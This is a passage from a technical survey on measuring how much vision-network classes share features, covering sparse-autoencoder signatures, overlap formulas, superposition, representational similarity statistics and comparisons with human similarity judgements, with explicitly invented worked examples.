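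A third rule keeps a fixed number of top latents per class. Lim, Choi and colleagues used it in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024). Their SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on the patch vectors and class token from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP network. They marked a latent as active on a patch if its value exceeded a small threshold, then counted its active patches across all images of the class. The latents with the highest counts represent the class.

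Adding up the patches on which a latent fires favours features that cover a large part of the image. If a grass latent fires on 120 patches in each of 10 out of 50 corgi photographs, its total is 1,200. A short-legs latent that fires on four patches in all 50 photographs has a total of only 200, although it describes a corgi better.

Using a fixed number of features also gives every class a signature of the same size, however varied its photographs are, while a single cut-off for all classes lets the size vary. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) applied such a cut-off to principal components, an older way of finding directions in activations. A feature counted as present in an image if its rescaled value was in the top 10% of all values. The images with the fewest features looked much alike, while those with the most included unusual examples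 and rare viewpoints. A class's signature may therefore be large partly because its photographs are varied.

Olson and colleagues start from the latents and list the classes that each one activates on, but their definition doesn't specify how many images of a class must activate it. Some cut-off is necessary, because if one image were enough, a single photo of a corgi beside a bicycle would add a bicycle latent to the corgi signature.

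There is decent evidence that signatures of this kind capture what the network needs to recognise a class. Lim and colleagues passed CLIP's activations through their SAE and switched off selected latents. Accuracy on ImageNet was 65% with every latent on and 0.1% with every latent off. Switching off the top latents of each class greatly reduced accuracy. Switching off the same number of random latents, or of the latents most active across the whole dataset, had little effect until many were off.

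Signatures based on activity still reflect whatever else is in the photographs, such as lawns. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) define a class by the connections the network needs to recognise it. They pair each photograph with a copy in which software has painted over the object, then send the copy's signal through one connection of the network at a time. They discard the connections for which this makes little difference, and the rest form the circuit for that class. The Jaccard index could also be used to compare two circuits, but it would measure shared connections rather than shared features.

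### Four formulas for overlap

Let A and B be the signatures of two classes, and let aₖ and bₖ be the mean activations of latent k for each class. Four measures of overlap are:

- Raw count: |A ∩ B|
- Jaccard index: |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
- Weighted Jaccard: Σₖ min(aₖ, bₖ) / Σₖ max(aₖ, bₖ)
- Cosine of mean activations: Σₖ aₖbₖ / (√Σₖ aₖ² · √Σₖ bₖ²)

The raw count doesn't adjust for the size of the signatures, so a class with 200 latents will tend to overlap more with other classes than a class with 20. The Jaccard index partly corrects for this, but if a signature of 20 latents lies wholly inside one of 60, the index is only 0.33. The index also doesn't account for strength, so a latent that barely passes the cut-off counts as much as the strongest one.

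The other two formulas use activation strength and don't need a cut-off. They differ in how they treat overall scale. If collies activated the same latents as corgis but twice as strongly, the weighted Jaccard would be 0.5 and the cosine would be 1. The cosine also depends heavily on the few strongest latents, because it multiplies activations. Latent values can't be negative, so the cosine can't be either. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that SAE vectors all lie in the same corner of the space for the same reason, and that this biases some similarity measures.

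None of the four formulas accounts for how many other classes have a given latent, although according to the size principle this affects how similar people judge two things to be. All four also treat two latents as completely different even if both stand for nearly the same thing, which can happen when an SAE splits one feature into several.

Averaging over a class also hides the variation between its images. Suppose half of all corgi photographs activate only a grass latent and the other half only a sofa latent, equally strongly, and the same is true of collies. The class means are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1, but a random corgi photograph and a random collie photograph share a latent only half the time. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares individual images instead, using ten ImageNet classes. Images from different classes had largely uncorrelated latents with every type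 of SAE tested. This is an easy test, because the classes include things as different as a fish, a spaniel, a French horn and a petrol pump.

### A worked example, and latents that fire for everything

The figures in this example are invented. A dictionary has 4,000 latents, and each class has a signature of 40 of them. Corgi and collie share 22 latents, so their Jaccard index is 22/58, or 0.38. Corgi and revolver share 10, so theirs is 10/70, or 0.14.

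A corgi and a revolver are unlikely to have a seventh of their combined features in common. Suppose ten latents fire for every class, perhaps because they respond to a sharp object in the middle of the picture, and these are the only latents the corgi and the revolver share. Removing them leaves 30 latents in each signature and lowers the Jaccard index to 12/48, or 0.25, for the two dogs and to 0 for the corgi and the revolver.

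The table also includes the two measures that use activation strength. The assumed mean activation is 3 for the ten universal latents, 1 for the other latents in a signature, and 0 for all the rest.

| Measure | Corgi–collie, all latents | Corgi–revolver, all latents | Corgi–collie, without the ten | Corgi–revolver, without the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 22 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0 |
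| Weighted Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cosine | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |

The cosine suffers most. With the universal latents included, it makes a corgi almost as similar to a revolver as to a collie.

Two signatures of 30 latents drawn at random from the remaining 3,990 would share about 0.2 latents on average (30 × 30 / 3,990). The two dogs share 12, far more than that, and the corgi and the revolver share about as many as expected by chance.

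This calculation assumes that every latent is equally likely to be in a signature, which is probably false. Jiang and colleagues found that a few of their features were very common and most were rare. If only 300 of the 3,990 latents ever appeared in a signature, the number of shared latents expected by chance would be 3 instead of 0.2. A safer baseline keeps the number of classes that each latent belongs to but shuffles which classes those are. The expected number of shared latents is then roughly the sum of qₖ², where qₖ is the share of classes that have latent k. In the example this comes to 10.2 with the universal latents included, so the 10 latents shared by corgi and revolver are about what chance would produce, and the universal latents don't have to be removed first.

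Removing common latents can discard features that similar classes should share. Bangachev and colleagues drop every latent that is active on more than 10% of inputs, reasoning that such a latent probably doesn't stand for one thing. That may be reasonable for the varied photographs they used. But about 12% of ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so on ImageNet this filter would discard a latent that is active on every dog and nothing else, which a corgi and a collie should share. It seems better to give common latents less weight, as the size principle does.

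If all signatures are the same size, removing the universal latents changes the Jaccard values but not their order, because the index then depends only on the number of shared latents. When sizes differ, the order can change, because ten extra shared latents raise the index much more for two signatures of 10 latents than for two of 100.

An overlap value means little without the typical value for the same network and dictionary. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used a CLIP network and an SAE to build a vector for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and reports an average cosine of 0.23 between these vectors. A cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable there, though it might look like evidence of shared features to a reader who expects unrelated classes to score zero.

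### Why whole activations don't give the overlap directly

Superposition distorts the cosine of two activation vectors, so the overlap is measured with an SAE, even though using the cosine directly would be simpler. A short calculation shows where the distortion comes from.

Suppose an image's features are a list z of n numbers, mostly zero, and the network stores them in m neurons as y = Az, where m is smaller than n. Each column of A is the direction of one feature. The inner product of two activation vectors is then

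y₁ · y₂ = (Az₁) · (Az₂) = z₁ᵀGz₂, with G = AᵀA

If all the feature directions have length 1, the matrix G has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries are the cosines between pairs of directions. If these cosines were all zero, the inner product would be z₁ · z₂, which counts only shared features. With more features than neurons, the cosines can't all be zero, so a feature that only one image has can raise or lower the similarity between the two images.

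In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, every off-diagonal entry of G is −½, so an item with only feature 1 and an item with only feature 2 have a cosine of −0.5. An item with features 1 and 2 and an item with features 1 and 3 also have a cosine of −0.5, even though they share one feature out of three. The Jaccard index is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, so it distinguishes two cases that the cosine between whole activations can't.

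The effect of interference between features in a large network depends on whether it cancels out. Bangachev and colleagues split the inner product of two activations into a part from shared features, a part from interference between different features, and noise. They show that the interference can grow with the number of active features and with how far their directions are from perpendicular. For example, two images might each have 40 equally strong features, with none in common, and the directions of any two features might have a cosine of 0.05 or −0.05. If the signs are random, the interference mostly cancels and the cosine similarity of the two images is typically within about 0.05 of zero. If all the signs are positive, the interference adds up and the cosine similarity is 0.68.

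Interference between features can reflect real similarity. If a network stored "corgi muzzle" and "collie muzzle" as separate features with similar directions, comparing whole activations would show the resemblance, but counting shared latents would not. The similarity of whole activations is therefore worth reporting alongside feature overlap.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied how superposition affects comparisons between two networks. They considered two networks that represent the same n features but pack them into m neurons along different random directions. The networks can be compared by computing the similarity of every pair of images from each network's whole activations, then correlating the two sets of similarities. Liu and colleagues show that when m is much smaller than n, this correlation is only about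 m/n. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons it is about 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features. Their simulations closely matched the formula.

They also found that the scores can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. For example, by their formula, two networks with the same 1,000 features would score about 0.20 if one had 450 neurons and the other had 150. Two networks with 1,000 features and 450 neurons each would score about 0.22 if they shared only 70% of their features. The second pair shares fewer features but scores higher because its networks compress their features less.

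"Overlap" in that study means features that two networks share, rather than features that two classes share within one network. Comparing a corgi with a collie and a revolver in DINOv2 involves only one matrix A, so the m/n result doesn't apply, but the interference described by G remains. Replacing the second network in the study's formula with perpendicular directions gives the correlation between images' similarity in features and their similarity in whole activations, which is about √(m/(m + n)). For DINOv2's 1,536 neurons and an assumed 12,288 features, that would be 0.33. This is probably too low for real classes, because the formula assumes random directions and features that occur independently. Two dogs share many features at once, such as fur, muzzles and paws, and these contributions add up while interference tends to cancel.

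The evidence from real networks is more mixed than the theory. Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from CLIP and a relative of DINOv2. For most pairs, sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents from one network predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's full activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct one network's activations from the other's latents, which is close to what the test measures.

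Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, avoided this problem by training an SAE separately on each network. In toy networks with 64 possible features, matching latents instead of neurons raised the similarity score considerably for networks of 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for networks of 8, which had few features in common. The score also rose in the deep layers of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Superposition therefore probably hides some shared features in real networks, but it is still unclear how much it distorts comparisons between classes in a single network.

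### Comparing the network with people

Measuring the overlap between every pair of classes gives a similarity matrix for the network, which researchers can compare with one built from human judgements. The usual method, representational similarity analysis, lists the pairs from both matrices in the same order and computes the correlation between the two lists. The lists include each pair once and omit the similarity of a class to itself.

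*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* recommends comparing ranks instead of raw values, because there is usually no reason to expect a straight-line relationship. Likewise, an increase in the Jaccard index from 0.1 to 0.2 needn't correspond to any fixed increase in a person's rating. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's τ_A compares every two pairs of classes. It is the number of comparisons where the two pairs are in the same order by Jaccard index and by human rating, minus the number where the orders are opposite, divided by the total number of comparisons.

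Spearman's correlation and Kendall's τ_A treat ties differently, which matters because many pairs of sparse signatures may share nothing and so tie at zero. Spearman's correlation is more likely to favour a crude model that predicts many ties over a more detailed and more accurate one. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, a study comparing vision models with the brain, uses τ_A for this reason.

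Significance tests need care because the pairs are not independent. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes appears in 999 pairs. If the corgi photographs happen to be unusual, all 999 values shift together. The standard solution is to shuffle the class labels of one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recompute the correlation each time. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* does this 5,000 times and computes

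p = (number of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

A low p-value shows only that the match is unlikely to be an accident of labelling. It doesn't show that the network captures fine distinctions, because one broad division can produce a high correlation. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, a study of brain recordings, makes this point about the division between living and non-living things. In its simulations, the method gives a positive result for any property that correlates with that division, even one with only two values. Many properties correlate with it, since artefacts tend to have more straight lines and corners than living things and to be harder to identify from colour or texture.

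The next table shows how strong this effect can be, using invented human similarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, for three animals and three artefacts. Network 1 distinguishes only between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups. Network 2 also makes this distinction, but it ranks the six pairs within the groups in exactly the opposite order from people.

| Pair | Human rating | Overlap in network 1 | Overlap in network 2 |
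|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi–collie | 9.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Revolver–rifle | 8.7 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Collie–trout | 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Corgi–trout | 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Rifle–violin | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Revolver–violin | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The nine animal–artefact pairs | 0.3 to 1.1, all different | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Spearman's correlation with the human ratings is 0.85 for network 1, even though this network doesn't distinguish a collie from a trout. It is still 0.75 for network 2, which represents a corgi as more similar to a trout than to a collie. Kendall's τ_A is lower, at 0.51 and 0.37 respectively, but still clearly positive.

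Network 1 also shows why the type of shuffle matters. Shuffling the six class labels produces a correlation this high one time in ten, because there are only ten ways to divide six classes into two groups of three. Wrongly shuffling the 15 pairs as though they were independent would produce one only once in 5,005 arrangements. With ten animals and ten artefacts, there are 92,378 ways to divide the classes into two groups of ten, so the same crude network would easily pass the correct test, in which the labels are shuffled.

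Researchers can address this by computing the correlation separately within animals and within artefacts, or by shuffling labels only within each group. Narrower groups may also need their own tests. ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds form 7,140 pairs, only 1.4% of the total, so a network could rank every pair of dogs wrongly and barely change the overall correlation. Each group also needs its own noise ceiling.

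## Whether related classes share features in vision networks

Related classes seem to share features in the few vision networks that researchers have checked. But the evidence covers only a small fraction of class pairs, and "related" usually means close together in WordNet or obviously alike to the researcher.

### Latents that match WordNet categories

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE per layer of DINOv2, each with 12,288 latents. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes it activates on and checked how well the list matches a WordNet category. For example, a latent that activates on both corgi breeds and no other class matches "corgi" exactly.

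The scoring starts from the lowest common hypernym (LCH), which is the smallest WordNet category that contains every class on the list. Two measures follow from it:

- Ontological coverage is the number of classes on the list divided by the number of ImageNet classes in that category.
- LCH height is the average number of steps up the hierarchy from the listed classes to that category.

Suppose a hierarchy has 20 animal classes, five of them dogs. Collie, pug, poodle and "corgi" are each one step below "dog", and "corgi" contains two classes, Pembroke and Cardigan. "Dog" is one step below "animal", and trout is two steps below "animal".

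| Classes the latent activates on | Smallest shared category | Coverage | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pembroke corgi | Pembroke corgi | 1/1 = 1 | 0 |
| Both corgis | Corgi | 2/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Both corgis and collie | Dog | 3/5 = 0.6 | 1.67 |
| All five dogs | Dog | 5/5 = 1 | 1.4 |
| All five dogs and trout | Animal | 6/20 = 0.3 | 2.33 |

Olson and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the coverage score. A latent for a single class automatically gets full coverage, and a latent that activates on every dog class gets a low score if it also activates on a trout. A latent that activates on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would also have a coverage of 1, because the smallest category that contains them is the whole hierarchy. Its height would show how broad that category is, so it is better to read the two measures together.

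Most latents in layer 24 are either single-class or indiscriminate, but the paper describes one exception that activates on seven of ImageNet's 59 bird species, a coverage of 0.119. In layer 36, by contrast, 90 latents activate on more than one class and have a coverage of exactly 1. Their categories include whales, woodwind instruments, warships and elasmobranchs (sharks and rays).

In their follow-up paper, Olson and colleagues added up the results for all 40 layers and compared them with two controls, random directions in activation space and DINOv2's own neurons.

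| | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |
| Random directions | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| DINOv2 neurons | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |

The count of 479 presumably excludes latents that activate on only one class, since these were common at layer 24 and would all score 1.

Both controls are probably too easy to beat. A neuron or a random direction has a non-zero value for nearly every image, while an SAE latent is zero for most images, so only the latents tend to have short lists of classes. The shuffled baseline from the previous section would be a fairer control because it keeps the length of each latent's list. A rough calculation suggests the result would hold with this baseline. If 100 (an assumed figure) of ImageNet's 499,500 class pairs each made up a complete category, and every latent at layer 36 activated on a random pair,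 only about 2.5 latents would have full coverage, compared with the actual 90.

Still, those 90 are only 0.7% of the dictionary, and many of them probably match very small categories. ImageNet has only two whales, the grey whale and the killer whale, so a latent can cover "whale" completely by activating on two classes. The follow-up's figures also suggest that the categories are small, because only 114 latents have a coverage between 0.75 and 0.99. If latents often covered large categories, more of them should fall in that range. For example, a latent that activated on 110 of 120 dog breeds would have a coverage of 0.92. Categories of two, three or four classes can't produce a value in that range.

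Olson and colleagues write in their discussion section that early layers align more strongly with the hierarchy, which contradicts their own results and is presumably a slip. They also trained a simple classifier on the class token at each layer, and found that the class token was useless for recognising classes in the early layers. Related classes could still share features early in the network, in the patch vectors, which the SAEs didn't cover.

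Coverage is also an indirect measure of whether related classes share features, because it scores latents rather than pairs of classes. If the 90 latents covered 90 different two-class categories, they would establish a shared latent for only 90 of the 499,500 pairs. Coverage also misses some real sharing, such as the 21 pairs of birds that share the low-scoring bird latent at layer 24. A latent for webbed feet would score badly too, since WordNet has no category for exactly the birds that have them. A fuller test would compute the Jaccard index for every pair of classes and check how it falls as WordNet distance grows.

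### Circuits for corgis and revolvers

Żukowska and colleagues compared pairs of classes with the Jaccard index, but they counted connections inside the network instead of features. A class's circuit is the small set of connections that the network needs to recognise that class. For this comparison they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and extracted each circuit from 128 photographs that the network classified correctly.

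The circuits for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis shared many more connections with each other than either did with the circuit for a revolver or a tench (a freshwater fish). The revolver's circuit was most like those of the rifle and the assault rifle and had little in common with those of animals. Shared backgrounds, such as lawns, are unlikely to explain the overlap between the corgis. The image copies used to find the circuits have the object painted over but keep the background, so connections that respond only to the background tend to drop out.

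The class names are a more plausible confounder. OpenCLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with a text vector for each class name, and the method keeps the connections that most affect this match. The names "Pembroke corgi" and "Cardigan corgi" share a word, as do "rifle" and "assault rifle", so the text vectors within each pair are probably similar. Connections that move an image's vector towards one name would then also move it towards the other, even if the two classes looked nothing alike. Żukowska and colleagues also extracted circuits from a classifier that learned from labels alone, and repeating the comparison on those circuits would help show whether the class names explain the overlap.

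The circuits also vary from run to run. The researchers extracted 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of photographs, and two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8. If the circuits are equally large, that means they share 75% to 89% of their connections, so small differences in overlap between pairs of classes mean little. Agreement between runs rose steadily as the number of photographs increased from 8 to 128, so larger samples would probably help. When the researchers counted only the connections that appeared in every run for a class, the dog breeds still shared far more of them with each other than with unrelated classes, so the pattern isn't just noise.

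Some of the overlap has nothing to do with relatedness. Żukowska and colleagues also extracted circuits for telling two classes apart, using ten very different classes that include tench, chain saw and church. Most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in the circuits of both classes. A network presumably needs many of the same connections to recognise anything, so only the difference in overlap between related and unrelated pairs is informative. That comparison also seems to cover only about two dozen classes, nine of them dogs and most of the rest artefacts. It is decent evidence that dog classes share more with each other than with machines, but it reveals little about finer distinctions.

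### Whether latents form a sensible hierarchy

Related classes could share features if latents form a hierarchy from general to specific. A photograph of a corgi would then activate latents for "animal", "dog" and "corgi", while a photograph of a collie would also activate the first two. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents form such hierarchies. They trained six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B, using captioned photographs from the web instead of ImageNet.

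For most SAEs, they had to reconstruct the hierarchy afterwards. They counted one latent as another's parent if it was active at least 90% of the time that the other was, giving more weight to images where the child was strongly active. They then tested, among other things, whether parents were more general than their children, whether children of the same parent were alike, and whether a parent's activation rose and fell with its children's.

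The standard TopK SAE did fairly well on the first two questions. On CLIP, about a third of its 6,144 latents fit into the hierarchy, parents were mostly more general than their children, and siblings were similar. On DINOv2, only about 14% of latents fit. Most of the hierarchies had just two levels, so they look more like loose groups than like WordNet. The main exception was an SAE that learns to reconstruct activations at several levels of sparsity at once, which produced five or six levels on CLIP. It grouped various birds under a "birds" latent, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens.

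The activation strengths were much less orderly, largely because of absorption. In hard absorption, a general latent switches off when a more specific one is active, so a "dog" latent might stay off for corgis because the "corgi" latent already accounts for them. Grandien and colleagues also identify a soft form, in which the general latent stays on but weakens as the specific one strengthens. They found many groups with this pattern in every type of SAE that produced a usable hierarchy. Their 90% rule excludes pairs with much hard absorption, so the study can't show how common the hard form is.

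Absorption can hide features that two classes share. In the earlier invented example, corgis and collies have 40 latents each and share 25, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.45. If a specific collie latent absorbed five of the shared ones, collies would have 35 of the original latents and share 20 with corgis, and the index would fall to 0.36 even though the network had not changed. So low overlap between two related classes is weaker evidence against shared features than high overlap is for them.

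The study also found hierarchies that make little sense to people:

- **Co-occurrence.** One parent responded mainly to birds flying against an open sky. Its children included latents for the moon and for plants, which have only a loose connection to it.
- **Noise.** Another group consisted mostly of latents with no consistent subject, some of which responded to placeholder graphics.
- **Forced structure.** One SAE had a fixed hierarchy, with 361 parents and 16 children under each. Its parents and children were active together by design, but the children often had no recognisable meaning. Under a parent for kitchens and living rooms, for instance, the children had no clear link to either.

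Other groupings are understandable but combine things people wouldn't ordinarily call similar. In CLIP, a latent for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, presumably because captions use the same word for both. The "birds" latent also covered angels, probably because they have wings.

Grandien and colleagues judged whether latents were alike using image embeddings, the summary vectors that a vision network produces. This let them score thousands of latents, but it risks grading a network's features by the network's own measure of similarity. They partly addressed this by applying the same scores to the ImageNet hierarchy, where the parent scored as more general than the child in 94% of cases. That supports the measure of generality, but it is less reassuring about groups such as "pool", where the network's grouping differs from WordNet's.

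### Classifiers with a few features per class

Some researchers avoid the problem of extracting features by building classifiers that have very few of them. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, gave each class about five features on average, with each feature counting for the class, against it or not at all. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, made the scheme stricter, so that anyone can count how many features two classes share. Their method has three steps:

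1. Train an ordinary network. ResNet50, for example, has 2,048 features in its last layer before classification.
2. Select 50 features and assign exactly five to each class. An optimiser looks for the assignment in which features correlate best with their classes, while avoiding features that duplicate each other. No two classes may have the same five.
3. Retrain the network with this assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to what its classes have in common.

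The score for a class is then the sum of its five features. On CUB-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, the resulting model (QPM) classified 85.1% of images correctly, compared with 86.6% for ResNet50. On ImageNet the figures were 74.2% and 76.1%. Networks can therefore recognise classes quite well from a few shared features, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks do so.

With 200 species, 50 features and five features per species, each feature is used by 20 species on average. The design therefore guarantees sharing, but it doesn't determine which species share features, since the optimiser is given no taxonomy or human descriptions. Similar classes still often get similar features. Rottweiler and Doberman have four features in common and differ only in one, which responds to the head. When a Doberman's head was missing from a photograph, the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler,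 as expected.

Norrenbrock and colleagues tested this more systematically on the birds. CUB-2011 comes with 312 visual attributes, and for each species it records the share of images in which people saw each attribute. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between these lists and picked the 25 most similar pairs of species. Their measure, structural grounding, adds up the model's similarities for those pairs and divides by the sum of the similarities from the attributes:

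structural grounding = Σ (model similarity) / Σ (attribute similarity)

The model's similarity between two classes is the cosine between their feature weights. For QPM, this equals the number of shared features divided by five. The comparison below includes SLDD-Model, an earlier classifier from the same line of work, and PIP-Net, which learns features that respond to typical parts of objects.

| Model | Features in total | Features per class | Structural grounding |
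|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 34.0% |
| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 6.7% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 23.4% |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 47.9% |

The attribute similarities of these pairs are probably close to 1 (0.97 for two species of cowbird), so QPM's score of 47.9% means that the two species in a pair share a little over two of their five features on average. Two species with randomly chosen features would share an average of only half a feature. This is good evidence that species with similar descriptions share more features in QPM, but it comes from only 25 of the 19,900 possible pairs and doesn't show whether overlap falls steadily as species become less alike.

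Comparisons between the models need more caution, because a cosine between vectors of 2,048 continuous weights isn't directly comparable to one between two sets of five. PIP-Net scores low because it has far more features than there are species, and many respond almost exclusively to one species, so even very similar birds share few of them. The same could happen in an SAE with 12,288 latents for 1,000 classes, where many latents could each respond to a single class. The number of features that related classes share may therefore depend as much on the size of the dictionary as on the network.

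*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a successor to QPM, goes further by making similar classes share features. It finds the pairs of classes that the original network treats as most similar and requires most of these pairs to have all but one feature in common. This makes explanations easier to follow, since a single feature then separates the two classes. Because the method imposes this overlap, high overlap in CHiQPM isn't evidence about what networks learn by themselves. The researchers warn that requiring too many such pairs would force some classes to share features for properties they don't have in common, which would make those features less reliable and reduce accuracy.

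### The missing human judgements

None of these studies asked people how similar two classes are. The bird attributes come closest to such judgements because people recorded them. But a similarity computed from attributes is only a prediction of what people would say, and such predictions were far from perfect for Tversky's vehicles. The attributes also describe only how the birds look.

This allows only fairly coarse conclusions. A latent that covers every dog matches WordNet perfectly whether people find a corgi more like a collie or a pug, and the circuit results would look much the same if the network reversed the similarities among dog breeds. Olson and colleagues suggest using taxonomies from studies of human perception in future work. These would still only sort classes into groups, so testing whether the amount of overlap follows human judgement requires similarity ratings or odd-one-out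 choices for individual pairs.

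## How well shared features predict human judgements

The similarity of whole activations follows human similarity ratings to some extent, and researchers can compute it without training a sparse autoencoder. A correlation between feature overlap and these ratings would therefore not be much of a reason, by itself, to use a sparse autoencoder. A better test of the second claim, that the amount shared follows human judgement, is whether overlap predicts the judgements at least as well as whole activations do.

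### What whole activations already predict

In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) collected ten similarity ratings, from 0 to 10, for every pair among 120 animal photographs. They then ran the photographs through three networks trained to classify ImageNet images, and took the inner product of each pair's activations in the last layer before classification. These inner products explained 32% of the variance in the ratings for CaffeNet, the shallowest network, 35% for GoogLeNet and 43% for VGG16 (correlations of 0.57 to 0.66). Older hand-designed image features, which describe edges and local patterns, explained less than 1%.

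The human ratings grouped the animals into nine sensible clusters. The network's similarities placed zebras near other zebras but lost most of the broader divisions. The set included several photographs of the same species, so part of the correlation between the network's similarities and the human ratings probably comes from easy pairs like two zebras.

Peterson and colleagues then gave each neuron its own weight:

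sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ

where xᵢₖ is the activation of neuron k for image i. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary inner product. When they fitted the weights to the human ratings, the variance explained in held-out data rose to 69% for CaffeNet, 72% for GoogLeNet and 84% for VGG16, and the lost clusters reappeared. They seem to have held out pairs rather than whole images, so the weights might do worse on new photographs. But the same procedure explained less than 1% after they shuffled the activations, so it wasn't just memorising the ratings. It seems that the networks already had most of the information people were using, and that the plain inner product weighted it badly.

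Weights fitted to human similarity ratings aren't necessarily the best for recognising animals. When Peterson and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 19 kinds of animal, it did slightly worse with the reweighted activations than with the original ones.

More accurate classifiers don't reliably match people better. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested a wide range of networks on people's odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023). For each set of three images, they found the two with the highest cosine similarity and checked whether the remaining image was the one the person had picked. Across networks, the correlation between the share of matching choices and ImageNet accuracy was only 0.10. Networks with the same training objective scored about the same even when their architectures differed, but scores varied considerably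 among copies of ResNet50 trained with different objectives. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled images, matched people substantially better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did score higher on another set of triplets, which the researchers built from the broad categories of CIFAR-100. So networks that classify better also seem to be better at grouping things by category, but not at predicting which things people find similar. This is another reason not to treat agreement with WordNet as agreement with people.

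Adjusting the activations helped a lot, as it did in the animal experiment. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to some of the THINGS choices, and it improved the match both on THINGS images it hadn't been fitted to and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. Later work by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, published in Nature in 2025, retrained whole networks, which then matched the majority choice on coarse-grained triplets more often than a typical person did. These networks learned from human judgements, so they aren't a fair baseline for plain feature overlap.

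For networks that haven't seen human judgements, the match is only moderate. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, compared 27 networks with human similarities for the 1,854 THINGS objects. The correlation was about 0.4 for networks trained on labels and about 0.5 for versions of CLIP. Most networks trained on images alone also reached about 0.4, but one that learned by filling in hidden parts of images reached only 0.1.

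Takahashi and colleagues then removed the object names from the human and network similarity matrices and used an algorithm to search for the pairing of objects that best aligned the two. If a network represents a violin's similarities to everything else much as people do, the algorithm should pair the network's violin with the human one. It paired about 20% of objects correctly for three of the CLIP networks and about 10% for some networks trained on labels. For networks trained on images alone, it did no better than chance, which is about 0.05%. It paired no objects correctly for one of these, even though similarities from networks of that type had a correlation of about 0.4 with the human ones.

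These percentages depend on which solution the algorithm finds. Several other networks trained with labels or text did well only when the researchers picked the solution with the most correct pairs. But the comparison suggests that a correlation of 0.4 can come mostly from broad categories.

Researchers can get a much closer match by using human dimensions as an intermediate step. They train a linear model to estimate each of the 49 dimensions of the first THINGS embedding from a network's activations, then use the estimates to calculate the similarity of any two images. Combining eight networks produced a correlation of 0.898 with human similarities for 48 objects that aren't in THINGS, compared with 0.838 when people rated the same objects on the 49 dimensions. But on sets from a single category, such as furniture or fruit, the method's best correlation was 0.54, and the method usually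 did worse than comparing whole activations. If shared features improve predictions of human judgements at all, they are therefore most likely to do so within categories, where there is more room for improvement.

### Counting shared units

Peterson and Griffiths ran the closest early test of overlap in a vision network alongside their study of the size principle. They used a version of the AlexNet classifier whose last hidden layer outputs only zeros and ones, so each photograph activated some set of the 4,096 units, much like a signature made of neurons instead of latents. For each pair of photographs, they multiplied the outputs unit by unit, which leaves a 1 only where both photographs activate the unit. They then fitted a non-negative weight to each unit so that the weighted count of shared units matched the human ratings as closely as possible. If all the weights were equal, this would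 be the raw count of shared units.

| Photographs | Units with a weight above zero | Share of all units | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 122 | 3.0% | 56% |
| Fruits | 302 | 7.4% | 41% |
| Furniture | 170 | 4.2% | 38% |
| Vegetables | 295 | 7.2% | 45% |
| Automobiles | 125 | 3.1% | 31% |

On average, about 5% of units received any weight (the paper's text gives about 4%). Units that were active for more photographs tended to get lower weights in all five sets, as the size principle predicts.

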